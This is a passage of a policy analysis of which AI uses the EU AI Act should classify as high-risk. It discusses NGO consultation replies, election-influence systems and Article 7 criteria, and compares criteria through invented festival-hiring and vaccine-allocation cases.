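In June and July 2025 the European Commission asked which uses it should add to the high-risk list or ban. Access Now wanted to add migration forecasts to the list, but to ban those that could lead authorities to stop people crossing a border. It also wanted to ban place-based crime prediction. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group, used the same text on these points in its reply, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025). The two replies are evidence of a shared position, but they are not independent assessments.

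Their distinction between migration forecasts is sensible because it depends on how a government uses them. However, one of their examples is awkward, a displacement forecast designed by the Danish Refugee Council, an aid organisation. The existing migration entries cover only systems used by public authorities or on their behalf, so a new entry with the same limit might not cover the council's own use. Without the limit, the heavier duties could fall on people trying to prepare food and beds. The mixed evidence from audits of crime maps supports compulsory testing better than it supports a complete ban. The Commission has not adopted any of these proposals so far.

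Some public authorities share the underlying concern. *Collective Societal Risks*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that EU rules focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems on society. The board is mainly interested in competition and trade, and its point is too general to settle which duties a city should have.

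Companies have an interest in a short list, since each new entry brings costs for those that sell the systems it covers. They also have a legitimate interest in clear entries, because a provider can check whether its product recruits workers but would struggle to check whether it "harms society".

Point 8(b) of Annex III covers systems meant to influence elections or voting, but not those whose output people never encounter directly, such as tools for organising a campaign. The draft guidelines appear to exclude voter-data analysis that only "informs". The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) suggests a more precise test, which would include such analysis when its output feeds directly into efforts to influence voters.

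Suppose a model estimates which districts have the most undecided voters. The estimates influence few votes if a university publishes them in a journal, but they help shape a campaign's effect on each voter if a party loads them into software that chooses which advertisements people see. The proposed test distinguishes between these uses, even though the model's output describes districts in both.

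The organisation would also exclude software that checks voter-eligibility lists from point 8(b), because the software's purpose is administrative. Yet an error in such software could stop a particular person from voting. The organisation bases its proposal on the purpose of the entry and gives little weight to whether a decision is individual or population-level.

### Other places to draw the line

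The AI Act already lists other possible criteria. Under Article 7(2), before the Commission adds a high-risk use, it must consider how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they can avoid the outcome, how reversible it is, and what redress exists. Wang and colleagues also consider severity and choice, and would require more justification for imposing a burden, such as detention, than for granting an opportunity.

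Two invented cases show how much the choice of criterion matters. In the first, a city uses software to rank 30 applicants for ten week-long jobs at a summer festival, each paying €500. This is recruitment, and the software profiles the applicants, so it is high-risk and the filter is unavailable.

In the second, a health ministry uses a forecast to divide vaccine among districts during a deadly epidemic. An inland district tests few people, so the forecast underestimates the disease there and the ministry sends the coast 20,000 doses that should have gone inland. If one in 500 of the inland residents who miss a dose dies while waiting, the error causes 40 deaths. If the same doses save one in 2,000 people on the coast, they prevent 10 deaths there, for a net loss of 30 lives. The forecast is probably not high-risk, because the ministry isn't judging anyone's eligibility or dispatching an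 emergency crew.

| Dividing line | Festival jobs | Vaccine forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it decide about a particular person? | Stricter | Lighter | Ignores the size of the harm |
| How severe is the worst likely harm? | Lighter | Stricter | Hard to judge before use |
| How many people does it affect? | Lighter | Stricter | Counts trivial effects |
| Can someone reverse the outcome? | Lighter | Stricter | Depends on how soon someone notices |
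| Can the people affected contest it? | Lighter, if the city offers a review | Stricter | Rewards an appeal process that exists only on paper |
| Does the output settle the outcome? | Depends on the hiring manager | Depends on the ministry | Ignores the size of the harm |

Four of the five alternatives put the vaccine forecast in the stricter tier. Whether the software's output determines the outcome doesn't distinguish the cases, because either a manager or a minister could follow the output blindly or barely look at it.

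None of the alternatives works well alone. Ranking systems by the number of people affected would put one that sends a leaflet to 500,000 homes above one that keeps a single prisoner in custody. Multiplying the number of people by the loss doesn't solve this, because a million people losing €1 each would count the same as 100 people losing €10,000 each. It seems better to rank systems by the severity of the possible harm first, and then by the number of people affected when the harms are similarly serious.

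The ability to contest a decision works better as a duty on agencies than as a criterion for classifying risk. If it were a criterion, an agency could move its system to a lower tier by publishing an appeal form, even if few people used it. Reversibility is a more useful criterion, but some errors can be reversed only if they are noticed early. A ministry that misallocates doses can redirect them if it notices the error in the first week, but doing so in the eighth week won't help people who have already died.

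One clear advantage of the test of whether a system decides about a particular person is that a provider can usually apply it before release. Judging severity in advance requires information the provider may not have, and a company assessing its own product has a reason not to look for it.

Article 7 avoids much of this problem by making the Commission judge severity when it revises the list. A provider then only has to check whether its system matches an entry. Vaccine allocation would be a strong candidate for a new entry because it arguably belongs to the area of essential services, errors can be fatal, and residents can't opt out of their district's share. The Commission would have to find that the risk is at least as great as that of uses already on the list, which include choosing staff for short-term jobs such as a week at a festival.

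The ward budget is a weaker candidate because the loss is mostly financial and the council can correct the split the following year. But a family that loses its home in the meantime may not get it back.
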